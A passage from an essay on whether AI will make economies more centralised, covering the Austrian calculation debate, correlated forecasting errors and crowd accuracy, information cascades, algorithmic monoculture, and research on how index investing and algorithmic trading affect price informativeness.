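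Economists of the Austrian school, the tradition of Mises and Hayek, object that transferring known facts is different from discovering new ones. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, and others had predicted that big data would make a planned economy possible. Boettke and Candela replied in *On the feasibility of technosocialism* (2023) that if one assumes perfect knowledge and unchanging conditions, the problem is "solved by hypothesis" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible*, 2023).

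The same reply applies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model. In the model, output is a fixed function of assets and effort, so whoever has the data also knows what each choice is worth. Two people with the same data never disagree, and nobody opens a café that fails. This is a reasonable simplification for restocking shelves, where yesterday's sales are a good guide to tomorrow's, but not for the bakery's second oven, whose value depends on bread sales that haven't happened yet.

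Some Austrian economists go further and claim that AI cannot discover anything new. *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* (Davidson, 2024) describes AI as backward-looking, because it learns only from past data, and entrepreneurs as forward-looking. But an entrepreneur's experience is also entirely in the past. The paper's supporting claim that LLMs cannot generalise beyond their training data relied on a 2023 study and now looks weak.

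One of Davidson's historical examples supports the opposing view almost as well as his own. General Motors had a system for sending local information to headquarters, but in the downturn of 1924 it found that it had no reliable figures for sales of its own cars. Davidson takes this to show that a firm's planners need information from outside markets. They do, but the company's president, Alfred Sloan, got that information by making dealers report and buying data on new registrations, and headquarters carried on planning.

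Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* names Brynjolfsson and Hitzig among its opponents and uses the Sony Walkman as an example of discovery. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched one anyway in 1979, over the objections of the rest of the company, and people found that they wanted it.

The Walkman is a good example, but it shows less than the essay claims. We remember it because it succeeded, and we don't hear about most of the products that executives launched against the evidence. Morita was also at the top of a large company and overruled the people below him, so the decision was centralised within Sony. It was decentralised only in that Sony didn't need permission from other electronics firms.

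The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a similar objection. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025), he argues that AI will struggle to predict the outcomes of complex systems, in which the parts influence one another. Investment returns are outcomes of this kind. But human investors have to predict them too, so the difficulty counts against AI only if people predict them better or if having many people make predictions helps.

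Supporters of planning have an answer to part of the Austrian case. *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate* (Dapprich and Greenwood, 2024) shows that planners don't need to know the efficient production methods beforehand. They can give a computer a long list of technically possible methods, and it will work out the most efficient combination, along with shadow prices for scarce inputs. The paper cites computer scientist Paul Cockshott's projection that a supercomputer could plan five years' output of 200 million products in 22 minutes, but he and others have so far tested such methods only on small artificial economies.

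This meets Boettke and Candela's demand for a way to sort viable methods from merely possible ones. But someone has to add each method to the list, and Dapprich and Greenwood admit that these proposals don't explain how a planned economy would encourage people to invent new methods. Their model also plans for whole sectors, so it might plan for more bread without determining which bakery should get an oven.

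The Austrian arguments mostly concern a fully planned economy, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not predict. As one reader commented on the Cosmos Institute essay, its arguments explain why total planning won't happen but do not rule out a society far more centralised than today's. For example, a bank that uses one model to make all its small loans still faces rivals and market prices, and its customers can leave.

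The model's most serious omission for that kind of partial centralisation is forecasting error. In its equations, nobody misjudges what a café will earn, so replacing a hundred managers' forecasts with one doesn't reduce accuracy. In practice, if headquarters overestimates the demand for bread, it may buy too many ovens in a hundred towns at once. A hundred managers would probably make more mistakes in total, but many of those mistakes would differ from town to town.

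## How much does a crowd lose when its members make the same mistakes?

When forecasts for different towns are wrong in different ways, their errors partly cancel in the total. The same is largely true when many investors value one company and their trades pull the share price towards something like an average of their views. How much cancels depends on how accurate the individual judgments are and how similar their errors are, so a crowd isn't always more accurate than a single judge.

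### The diversity identity

Suppose a share in the chip maker is really worth $100, and four investors value it at $80, $90, $120 and $130. Their average is $105, so as a crowd they miss by 5, and the squared error is 25. Their individual squared errors are 400, 100, 400 and 900, which average 450. The forecasts also differ from one another. Their average squared distance from $105, the spread, is 425, and 450 − 425 = 25. The same subtraction works for any set of forecasts:

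squared error of the average = average squared error − spread of the forecasts

*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) traces this identity to a 1994 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby on combining predictive models. Since the spread can't be negative, the crowd's squared error is never larger than its members' average squared error.

Now suppose all four investors use the same model and value the share at $108. Each is closer to the true value than any of them was before. But their estimates have no spread to subtract, so the crowd's squared error is 64 instead of 25.

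When estimates spread further apart, their average squared error also tends to rise, so more disagreement does not always make a crowd more accurate. If the investor who said $130 had said $170, the spread would have risen from 425 to 1,225, the average squared error from 450 to 1,450, and the crowd's squared error from 25 to 225. In *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, Nobre and Fontanari (2020) asked students to guess the number of sweets in a jar, the length of a paper strip and the number of pages in a book. They drew thousands of random groups from the guesses and found no meaningful correlation between a group's spread and its error.

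The identity also applies only to averages. If three loan officers vote on the bakery's loan and two are wrong, the group's decision is wrong, while its members' average error rate is only two-thirds. Wood and colleagues show that the effect of disagreement on right-or-wrong decisions like this depends on the correct answers.

### A thousand judges can be worth two

The identity describes one set of forecasts after the event. To say what to expect beforehand, suppose there are N judges who are right on average. Each one's error has variance σ², which is the squared error to expect from one judge alone, and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors contains N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

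[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As the crowd grows, the term divided by N shrinks, but ρσ² stays the same. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to AI traders and calls ρσ² the floor.

The average of M independent judges would have variance σ²/M. Setting this equal to the expression above and solving for M gives the effective number of judges:

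M = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

| Error correlation (ρ) | 10 judges | 1,000 judges | Limit for very large crowds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

However large a crowd grows, it is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent members, where ρ is the correlation between any two members' errors. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied a more general form of this problem in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called the upper bounds "remarkably low". *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of limit for panels of AI judges, and in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) a panel of nine was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

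The effective number of judges can mislead because it falls fastest while the error is still small. When ρ rises from 0 to 0.05, a crowd of 1,000 loses about 980 effective judges, but the variance of its average rises only from 0.001σ² to 0.051σ². When ρ then rises to 0.7, the crowd loses only about 18 more, but the variance rises to 0.7σ². Since ρ was surely never zero among human investors who read the same newspapers, most of the fall in the effective number happened long before AI, but most of the possible rise in error did not.

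Splitting the crowd between several models helps, but each added model helps less. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.7 between users of the same model and 0.4 between users of different ones. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured roughly these values for small models in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. With 1,000 investors on one model, the effective number is 1.4. Two equally popular models raise it to 1.8 and five raise it to 2.2, but it cannot exceed 2.5 however many models are added.

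### When one shared model does better

People may still do better with a shared model, because its accuracy can offset the loss of independence. A large crowd without bias does better with whichever option gives the lower ρσ², the correlation between members' errors multiplied by the variance of each member's error.

Suppose people value the chip maker's shares with σ = 20 and ρ = 0.1. A large crowd then has a floor of 0.1 × 400 = 40. Suppose investors who use a model have σ = 8 and ρ = 0.7. Their correlation is below 1 because they ask the model different questions and sometimes overrule it. Their floor is 0.7 × 64 = 44.8, so the human crowd does slightly better, even though the typical person's squared error is more than six times that of the typical model user.

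These numbers are invented, and small changes reverse the result. A model with σ = 7.5 would have a floor of 39.4 and win. The original model would also win if the correlation among people were 0.12, because their floor would then be 48. In general, the model wins if its squared error divided by a person's is less than the human correlation divided by the model's. Here the ratio of correlations is 0.1/0.7, so the model's squared error has to be less than a seventh of a person's.

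Which group does better also depends on the size of the crowd. With N judges, the variance is 360/N + 40 for the people and 19.2/N + 44.8 for the model users. With 1,000 judges the people's variance is lower, at 40.4 against 44.8, but with ten it is much higher, at 76 against 46.7. The two are equal at 71 judges. Thousands of investors have a view on a large listed company, but a bakery may be judged by one loan officer, whose variance is 400 without the model and 64 with it. For any single small loan, then, the case for using the model is much stronger than the case for relying on the loan officer alone. For all small loans together, it also matters whether the model makes the same mistake about every bakery.

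Improving the model may help the crowd less than it helps each user. Ross and colleagues note that a more capable model might reduce σ² and raise ρ at once, for instance because capable models pick up the same patterns in the data. If σ fell from 8 to 7 while ρ rose from 0.7 to 0.9, each user's squared error would drop by nearly a quarter, from 64 to 49, but the crowd's floor would barely move, from 44.8 to 44.1. Tests of one model at a time would detect only the drop in each user's error.

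Combining the people's average with the model users' average is more accurate than using either alone, at least on these numbers. If the errors in the two averages are uncorrelated, weighting them equally gives a squared error of (40 + 44.8)/4 = 21.2, about half that of either alone. With a correlation of 0.5, the squared error is about 32, which is still an improvement. The gain disappears if people start taking their opinions from the model, because they then repeat its errors.

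The calculations so far assume that judges are right on average. If they share a bias, its square is added to the error, whatever the size of the crowd. A model that overvalues every chip maker by 5 has an error floor of 44.8 + 25 = 69.8. People share biases too. In Nobre and Fontanari's experiment, 139 guesses at the number of pages in a 784-page book averaged 561. In the jar experiment, 105 students' guesses averaged 531 for a jar of 636 sweets. A single guess picked at random was more likely to be within 5% of the truth than the average of twenty or more, because averaging more guesses brought the result closer to 531.

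Bias is easier to fix than correlated error, because a mistake that always goes in the same direction shows up in a track record, and a user can subtract it. But the user first has to wait for the outcomes, which takes months for a consumer loan and perhaps ten years for a chip factory.

### Copying other investors

Investors can also lose independence by watching one another. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives the example of 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out believing there is a 51% chance that A is better. Each person also has a private hint, and all the hints are equally reliable. Ninety-nine favour B, but the one person whose hint favours A chooses first and goes to A. The next person works out what that hint must have been. It cancels her own hint for B, so she falls back on the 51% and goes to A too. She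 would have gone there whatever her hint, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and reasons as she did. So does everyone after that, and all 100 end up at A.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presented a similar model in the same year. In an informational cascade, people do best to follow what others did, whatever their own information suggests. Suppose three investors, Ann, Bob and Carol (names taken from *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), decide in turn whether to back a start-up that is as likely to succeed as to fail. Each has private evidence that is right 70% of the time.

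Ann has good evidence and invests. Bob sees her invest and infers that her evidence is good. If his own evidence is good he invests too, and if it is bad it cancels Ann's, so he tosses a coin. Suppose he invests. Carol has bad evidence, but she has seen two people invest, and Bob probably had good evidence too. She puts the chance of success at 57% and invests. She would also have invested with good evidence, so the next investor learns nothing from her decision, and everybody after her is in the same position.

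With these numbers, the formulas in the 1992 paper imply that a long line of investors settles on the right decision about 75% of the time. One investor alone would be right 70% of the time, so the information of thousands of people adds about five percentage points. If investors could see one another's evidence and not just their decisions, they would almost certainly get it right.

Cascades are fragile because the people in them are never very sure. If someone published one more piece of bad evidence, no better than Carol's, an investor whose own evidence was bad would stop investing, and others could learn from investors' decisions again. Banerjee suggests keeping the first few people from seeing what others chose, which can leave the group better off on average. Prices also help, because when early buyers push up the price of a share, a person with bad news has more reason to sell. A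 bank deciding whether to lend to a bakery that two other banks have refused has no such price to look at.

Monoculture can look like a cascade from outside, since everyone makes the same choice, but it needs different remedies. In a cascade, people have independent evidence but don't use it, so publishing the evidence or hiding earlier decisions brings it back into use. Investors who rely on one model may have no independent evidence, and sharing their reasons would only repeat the same ones. They need a different source of information or a different way of interpreting it. The two problems can also combine, as when a model's inputs include news about what other investors have bought.

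### A better ranking that leaves everyone worse off

Averages describe start-up funding poorly, because once a fund picks a company, other funds choose from what is left. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied such choices with two firms that each hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms go in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. They proved that under certain conditions there is always an algorithm, more accurate than the firms' own rankings, that each firm will choose whatever the other does. Yet the two firms would hire better people if neither used it.

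The proof needs two conditions. The firm that chooses second must do better with a fresh, equally accurate ranking than with the next name on its rival's list. It must also gain when its rival chooses badly.

A small example with start-ups shows the size of the effect. Suppose two funds can each back one of three start-ups, worth 100, 50 and 0. The example uses the Mallows model, one of the ranking models in the paper, in which a ranking becomes less likely with every pair that it puts in the wrong order. A fund's own ranking puts the best start-up first 57% of the time, and the shared algorithm does so 60% of the time. Each fund can then expect the following:

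| | Rival ranks for itself | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Fund ranks for itself | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Fund uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each fund earns more with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both use it and get 61.8 each, when they could have had 62.1. The loss comes from cases where the algorithm ranks the best start-up last. Both funds then miss it, but with separate rankings one of them might have spotted it. The best start-up goes unfunded 12.7% of the time with the shared ranking and 11.6% with separate ones.

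The loss is about half a percent, and it occurs only in a narrow range. Once the algorithm puts the best start-up first more than about 60.5% of the time, both funds are better off sharing it. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are also small, about 4% in one and 0.2% in another. In some versions of their model sharing does no harm, and in one case with 15 candidates the second firm does better with its rival's list. The theorem is weak evidence that monoculture does great damage, but it is still important because it refutes the natural assumption that a tool that is better for each user must be better for users as a group.

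An earlier paper left open how bad the loss can get. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, by Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), shows that firms choosing selfishly always get at least half of the best achievable total, for any number of firms and sources of advice. They call this "rather reassuring", but losing half would be a disaster in practice. Investment also may not meet the conditions for this bound. No candidate can have negative value, but a bad investment can lose money. Every source of advice must also be more likely than not to rank any two candidates correctly. A model that consistently underrates businesses with few records would break this condition, and with enough such bias there is no limit on the loss.

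### Diversity against ability

In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page argued that a team picked at random from a pool of capable people can beat a team of the best individuals, because the best tend to think alike. Suppose a business plan can be poor, fair, good or excellent. One adviser can turn a poor plan into a fair one and a good plan into an excellent one, but can't improve a fair one. Another can only turn fair plans into good ones. Together they always reach an excellent plan, while two copies of the stronger adviser can't get a poor or fair plan past fair.

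The mathematician Abigail Thompson harshly criticized Hong and Page's theorem in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She showed that it assumes that no solver always succeeds alone, that all of them together always succeed, and that extra copies of a solver add nothing. In the proof, the "best" team consists entirely of copies of the single best solver, and the random team is large enough to include every type, so the conclusion follows almost immediately. Thompson also reran Hong and Page's computer simulation and found that teams chosen for maximum diversity did worse than the median random team.

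Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, removed the theorem's copies of each problem solver, changed some other assumptions and proved a theorem in which ability beats diversity. A replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, reached a milder conclusion, that diversity may sometimes win but these models can't reliably show when. According to *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, random teams are more varied in their approach than expert teams when a problem has many dead ends and many possible approaches. Those conditions seem to fit founding a company better than scoring a car loan.

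Thompson objected to the theorem's use of copies because people, unlike algorithms, don't duplicate one another exactly. The objection has less force for AI investors, since a thousand accounts running one model are close to the copies in the theorem. But Romaniega argues that the theorem requires somebody who can improve on a solution where the others are stuck, so being different isn't enough. A loan officer who is less accurate than the model on most loans can do that for the bakery if she knows about the school.

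## Who gathers new information when most investors follow an index or a model?

The loan officer knows about the school because she visits the town, and her bank pays for the visits. An investor also has to decide whether information is worth paying for, which depends partly on how many others are already gathering it. Formulas for crowd judgment usually leave out this decision and take each judge's information as given.

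Marco Sammon, who teaches finance at Harvard, described a fellow student's job in *How are Passive Investors Affecting the Stock Market?*, an interview on the Rational Reminder podcast. A fund manager sent the student around rural Massachusetts to count recreational vehicles at dealerships, hoping to predict sales before the manufacturers reported them. This can be profitable if one fund does it. If a hundred people are counting the same vehicles, their trades will already have moved the share price, and another person would gain little by counting them too.

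### The Grossman-Stiglitz paradox

Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), showed that as long as information costs something, a market can't settle where prices reflect everything anyone could find out, or where nobody does research. If prices already reflected everything, research would earn nothing, so nobody would pay for it, and the information would never get into prices. If nobody did research, the first person to do some would make a lot of money.

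Some invented numbers show where it does settle. An investor gains $100 from research if nobody else does any, and the gain falls in a straight line to zero as the informed share of investors rises to 100%. Research costs $20. When half of investors are informed, the next one gains $50 for $20, so more people join in. When 90% are informed, each gains only $10, and some give up. The informed share s stops moving where

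100 × (1 − s) = 20

which is at 80%. Prices are then still wrong by an amount worth $20 to whoever finds it, and they stay wrong, because finding it costs $20.

In the model that Grossman and Stiglitz solved, an asset's return has one part that investors can learn by paying a cost c and another part that nobody can learn. Investors who don't pay try to infer the learnable part from the price. They can't do this exactly, because some trading is noise, meaning that it has nothing to do with the asset's value, as when somebody sells shares to buy a house. The squared correlation between the price and the learnable part works out as

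R² = 1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n

where a is how strongly investors dislike risk and n is the variance of the learnable part divided by that of the unlearnable part. This is a measure of price informativeness, how much a market price reveals about what an asset will earn. If ac is 0.1 and n is 1, it is 78%. Halving the cost of research raises it to 89%.

The amount of noise does not appear in the formula. Extra noise hides what researchers know, which makes research more profitable, so just enough people start doing it to cancel the effect of the noise. This surprising result may not hold under other assumptions, because Grossman and Stiglitz could prove their claims only for this example, with its convenient assumptions about risk and probability.

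### How much of the market follows an index

Index funds are the largest natural experiment in investing without judging companies. They rely on prices set partly by other people's research, which they do not help pay for. According to the Investment Company Institute's *Active and Index Investing, June 2026* (2026), American index funds held $21.88 trillion at the end of June, against $18.83 trillion in actively managed funds. Index funds held 63.8% of the assets in funds that buy American shares.

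People and institutions also hold shares directly, so index funds don't own most of the market. According to the institute's *2026 Investment Company Fact Book*, all US funds, index and active, held 33% of US corporate equity at the end of 2025. Multiplying the two percentages gives index funds very roughly a fifth.

Others follow an index without using an index fund. A state pension fund, for example, may buy all thousand companies in an index itself. Sammon and Alex Chinco estimated the total from trading on days when an index changes. Anyone who tracks the index has to buy shares in a company when it joins, in proportion to its weight. Dividing the value of trades in that day's closing auction by the weight therefore gives the amount of money tracking the index. They estimated that this money made up 33.5% of the American market in 2021, about double the 16% that index funds held. The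 total includes active managers who keep part of their money in the index because they have run out of ideas for investing it.

Individual savers are probably right to give up on picking fund managers. Morningstar's *European Active/Passive Barometer* (Gorbatikov and Garcia-Zarate, 2026) found that, as of mid-2026, only 11.9% of active share funds in Europe had succeeded against comparable passive funds over ten years. For everyone else, it matters whether enough research remains.

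### Prices before and after earnings news

The month before a company announces its earnings is a natural place to look for signs that investors are doing less research. Suppose the chip maker's shares rise 5% over that month, including the day of the announcement. If four of those five percentage points came before the announcement, investors had worked out most of the news for themselves, but if only one did, they had mostly waited for the company to report it.

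Sammon (2025), in *Passive Ownership and Price Informativeness*, concludes that investors increasingly wait for earnings announcements. He estimates that thirty years of growth in passive ownership cut the information in prices ahead of these announcements by about a quarter of its average level. An earlier presentation of the work, Sammon (2022), covers American shares from 1990 to 2018. A rise of 15 percentage points in a company's passive ownership, about the average increase between the 1990s and the 2010s, was associated with a 5.9-point increase in the share of its annual volatility that fell on earnings days. It was also associated with 1.7 fewer analysts following the company, out of an average of 8.6.

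Companies that index funds own heavily could differ in other ways, so Sammon also compared companies that had just joined the S&P 500 or moved between two Russell indexes with similar companies that had not. Prices reflected upcoming earnings less well after both kinds of change. But joining an index raised passive ownership by only about one percentage point, and it is risky to extrapolate from that to a much larger rise. Applied to a 15-point rise, his S&P 500 estimate implies that the earnings-day share of volatility should have risen by 28 percentage points, nearly twice the actual increase. The Russell estimate implies a rise of about 6 points, in line with the simple correlation. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size. Bennett, Stulz and Wang (2020), in *Does Joining the S&P 500 Index Hurt Firms?*, also found that share prices became less informative after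 a company joined the index.

The January 2022 revision of *On Index Investing* (Coles, Heath and Ringgenberg, 2017) reaches the opposite conclusion, also using the Russell indexes. The Russell 1000 holds the thousand largest American companies and the Russell 2000 the next two thousand. A company that drops from the Russell 1000 to the Russell 2000 goes from being among the smallest in its index to among the largest, and index funds then own about two percentage points more of it. Since 2007 a company has had to cross the boundary by a set margin before it moves, and whether it just crosses that margin or just misses it is close to luck. Coles and colleagues compared companies within 100 places of the margin, from a year before the possible move to a year after, between 2007 and 2016.

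The study found less research on companies after they entered the Russell 2000. Daily requests for a company's official filings fell from 205 to 159, and the number of analyst reports fell by about a tenth. Neither result is statistically strong alone, but companies leaving the index had increases of similar size, which makes both more believable. Yet prices seemed to reflect information no less well. They were no more predictable over four or eight days, showed no more mispricing on a measure combining eleven known anomalies, and took no longer to finish reacting to earnings.

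Coles and colleagues add index investors to the Grossman-Stiglitz model to explain how indexing can reduce research without making prices less informative. As more people index, the same fraction of the remaining active investors do research, so total research falls. But in the original equations, if the number of researchers halves, prices can stay as informative only if random trading, which obscures what researchers know, also halves.

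The effect on prices depends on which investors switch to an index fund or an AI model. If they used to buy meme stocks, the switch removes noise from the market and might even improve prices. But if they were clients of a manager who does original research, such as counting vehicles, the market loses a researcher.

### How far other investors make up the difference

*How Competitive Is the Stock Market?* (Haddad, Huebner and Loualiche, 2025) measures how many more shares investors buy when the price falls. An index fund doesn't respond to the price. If other investors respond more strongly to make up for this, the market's overall response might not change.

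"How Competitive Is the Stock Market?" uses the detailed holdings of American institutional investors to compare how the same investor trades shares held alongside many index funds and shares held alongside aggressive traders. Investors trade more aggressively where others trade less, but this offsets only two-thirds of the loss in responsiveness to price. Active investing fell by 32% over twenty years, and demand for individual shares became 11% less responsive to price.

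As fewer investors remain active, they may make up less of any further fall in active investing. In the March 2024 version of their paper, Haddad and colleagues estimate that an active investor cuts her own responsiveness by about 3 units for every unit the market's responsiveness rises. Their model implies that the share of a small fall in active investing that is not made up is 1/(1 + 3A), where A is the active share of investors. With two-thirds of investors active, this share is a third, so the other two-thirds of the fall is made up. With only a fifth active, over 60% would not be made up. A fifth is well outside the range of their data, and the 3 might change, but the result is plausible because fewer investors would be left to step in.

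Investors can respond to a price without knowing anything new about the company. For example, they can buy more of a carmaker's shares when the shares look cheap, without having visited a dealership.

Exchange-traded funds (ETFs), whose shares trade all day, may also add noise to prices. When customers buy an ETF, dealers buy the companies in it, regardless of their view of those companies. Ben-David, Franzoni and Moussawi (2018), in *Do ETFs Increase Volatility?*, used changes to the Russell indexes from before 2007 and found that the extra ETF ownership raised a typical company's volatility from the median to the 65th percentile. Most of the effect of ETF money on prices reversed within 40 days, as one would expect of noise, because real news moves prices permanently. American ETFs held $2.5 trillion when they wrote, and $15.8 trillion in June 2026 according to Randall (2026), in *ETF market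 hits $16 trillion as risky new products flood the field*.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study measured. If nobody researched the chip maker between earnings announcements, its price could still move without any pattern and then jump straight to the right level on each earnings day. It would pass all the tests that Coles and colleagues ran on past returns and on the reaction to earnings, but fail Sammon's. Both results can therefore be true if investors still respond correctly to published news but learn less before it comes out.

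The finding of no effect is also weaker than it looks. The tests in *On Index Investing* could reliably detect only changes of at least a sixth to a third of a standard deviation. Sammon estimates that the entire thirty-year rise in passive ownership had an effect of about a sixth of a standard deviation. A move between Russell indexes changes passive ownership by perhaps a tenth as much, so a proportional effect would be around one-sixtieth. The measures differ, and other institutions also adjust their holdings when a company switches indexes, but even an effect three times as large would be far too small for these tests to detect.

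Results also depend on the method. An October 2017 draft by Coles and colleagues used an older way of comparing companies around the boundary and found that index investing added noise to prices, but the version with the newer method did not find this.

Theory doesn't settle the question either. In the model in *More risk, more information*, steady buying by passive investors makes it cheaper for a company to raise money, so it takes more risk, and its riskier earnings give active investors more reason to study it. Markets do adapt in some ways. *The Disappearing Index Effect* (Greenwood and Sammon, 2024) reports that joining the S&P 500 raised a company's share price by an average of 7.4% in the 1990s but by less than 1% over the past decade, although far more money now tracks the index. This is good evidence that other investors have learned to meet predictable demand, which they can do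 without researching companies.

On balance, index investing has probably moderately reduced how much investors find out in advance, but prices have kept working. Nobody has observed a market in which 80% or 90% of the money follows an index.

### When fast traders take the reward

Investors can also do less research because other traders collect the profit from it. Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, studied 54,879 stock-quarters, each covering one company for three months. Algorithmic trading usually makes prices react faster to information that someone already has. But Weller found that where algorithmic trading was one standard deviation higher, prices contained 9% to 13% less information in the month before scheduled announcements.

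A likely reason is that an investor who has learned something needs time to buy. If she wants a million shares and splits the order into small pieces, a fast program may detect the pattern after the first few and buy ahead of her, so she pays more for the rest. If this happens often enough, she stops paying for research, and the program has no informed orders left to detect.

The programs in Weller's data did not need to understand the companies. They could make prices adjust faster but reflect less information just by being good at spotting people who understood the companies.

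### Why prices matter outside the market

Missing research affects companies and lenders as well as traders, because they also use prices to make decisions. Suppose the chip maker announces its $8 billion factory and its shares fall sharply. Some of the sellers may work with its customers and know that those customers are about to order less. The chip maker's managers can't ask the sellers, but they can see the fall in price and reconsider the factory. A bank that is about to lend to one of the chip maker's suppliers can reconsider the loan for the same reason.

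Bond, Edmans and Goldstein reviewed this research in *The Real Effects of Financial Markets* (2012). Prices affect real decisions because managers and others learn from them, and because managers' pay and the threat of a takeover depend on them. The review separates how well a price forecasts a company's value from whether it gives decision-makers information they need and don't already have, two things people usually confuse.

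If every investor had an AI model that read a chip maker's annual report perfectly, the share price would be an excellent forecast. But the company's managers would learn almost nothing from it, because they wrote the report.

Direct evidence of harm to companies is thinner than the evidence on prices. In a Duke University dissertation, Yan (2019) found that where there was more algorithmic trading, companies' investment followed their share prices less closely and their operating performance later got worse. Managers may have had less to learn from prices, but programs may also trade more in companies that are already heading for trouble. For index funds, it is unclear whether to expect harm at all. *Passive Ownership and Investment Efficiency* presents one argument that passive owners help managers learn from prices and another that they hinder it.

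### What AI does to the reward for research

An index fund has no opinion about the chip maker, whereas a model does, so its mistakes can move the price. A model can also do some of the research itself. Evidence from index funds therefore carries over only in part, and whether AI raises or lowers the reward for finding new facts depends on which part of the work it changes. The $100 example gives a rough idea:

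| What changes | Investors who do their own research | Value of what the price still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | $20 |
| AI halves the cost of research | 90% | $10 |
| AI finds half the information in public data, for everyone | 60% | $20 |
| Fast programs take 60% of a researcher's gain | 50% | $50 |

In the optimistic case, AI makes research cheaper. The student still counts vehicles, but a model does the rest of the analysis in a minute, so funds can afford to send students to more places. Prices then reflect more information, as the Grossman-Stiglitz formula predicts.

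The result changes if a model can count the vehicles from satellite pictures that anyone can buy. The price then already reflects that half of the information, and a researcher can earn at most $50 from the rest. Fewer people go out and look, yet the price is no less accurate than before. If public data held more than 80% of the information, nobody would go at all. This does no harm in the example, because there is only one thing to find. But a student who walks around dealerships may also hear that a manufacturer's new vehicle leaks, which he wasn't looking for and satellite pictures couldn't show.

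Weller's case is the worst for price accuracy. A researcher who keeps only 40% of her gain needs $50 of mispricing to cover a cost of $20, so prices can stay wrong by more than twice as much as if she kept all of it. AI that is better at recognising informed orders would reduce the share she keeps. Investors may also spend what they save through AI on being faster. In the model in *Speed Acquisition*, better information technology can make prices less accurate for roughly this reason.

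All these cases assume that the model reads public data correctly. If a popular model instead undervalues the chip maker, anyone who checks the valuation and finds the error can buy the shares cheaply. A shared error therefore raises the reward for independent research, which is the best reason to expect some correction. How much of the error is corrected depends on whether the person who spots it has enough money and can wait until others see it.

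Grossman and Stiglitz observed that when information is very cheap, nearly everyone is informed and believes nearly the same thing, so few people have a reason to trade. Citing Hayek, they remarked that price systems matter only when information is costly. AI makes much information cheap, but so far mostly information that somebody has already written down. Finding out what a chip maker's customers privately plan to order is as expensive as ever.

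### Models of knowledge collapse

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024), a theoretical paper by Andrew Peterson, extends the worry beyond markets. In its model, people can learn from the full range of what is known or, at a lower price, from an AI that leaves out rare knowledge. When AI is 20% cheaper, public beliefs in the main example end up 2.3 times further from the truth than when it has no price advantage. The damage is smaller if people quickly notice that rare knowledge has become valuable and pay for it.

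Peterson's result depends heavily on the assumption that AI leaves out unusual information, which he builds into the model rather than deriving. That assumption is reasonable for a person who asks one short question and accepts the usual answer, but less so for an investor who asks an AI to list every reason that answer might be wrong.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, by Daron Acemoglu and co-authors, models good decisions as requiring both general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. In the model, accurate advice from an AI agent helps each person decide better today, but it replaces the work that keeps general knowledge up to date. If the advice is accurate enough and people readily give up that work, general knowledge eventually disappears. More accurate advice can therefore leave people worse off in the long run, whereas better ways of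 pooling what people learn always help.

This conclusion also depends on AI itself adding nothing to general knowledge. An AI agent that paid people to count vehicles and published the results would add to it.

When some investors stop doing research, it becomes more profitable for others in the Grossman-Stiglitz model, so the decline stops by itself. In Acemoglu's model, the decline leads to further decline, because a person's own effort is worth less when there is less general knowledge to combine it with. Short experiments can't easily settle which model is right. Researchers have studied trading during ChatGPT outages, for example, but an outage of a few hours won't show whether fewer people are training as analysts.

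Grossman and Stiglitz are probably the better guide for a large listed company. Someone who learns that the chip maker's next product works can buy $50 million of its shares, and the profit can pay for a lot of research. The loan officer who learns about the school can make one loan of $80,000. If the bank's margin is three percentage points, the loan earns about $2,400 in the first year, which has to cover the cost of her visits. She also knows what to look for because older colleagues taught her. If her bank and its rivals all stop sending people to towns, knowing about a school will become more profitable, but there may be hardly anyone left who would think to ask about one.

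## Did algorithmic trading make investors act alike?

Investors have used programs to place some of their orders on American exchanges since the 1980s, mostly without incident. But on a few days, programs sold together and prices fell very fast, for a different reason each time. In October 1987, many investors were following the same selling rule. In August 2007, funds that had built their models separately turned out to hold the same shares. In May 2010, programs written for different purposes triggered one another's selling.

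### October 1987: a shared selling rule

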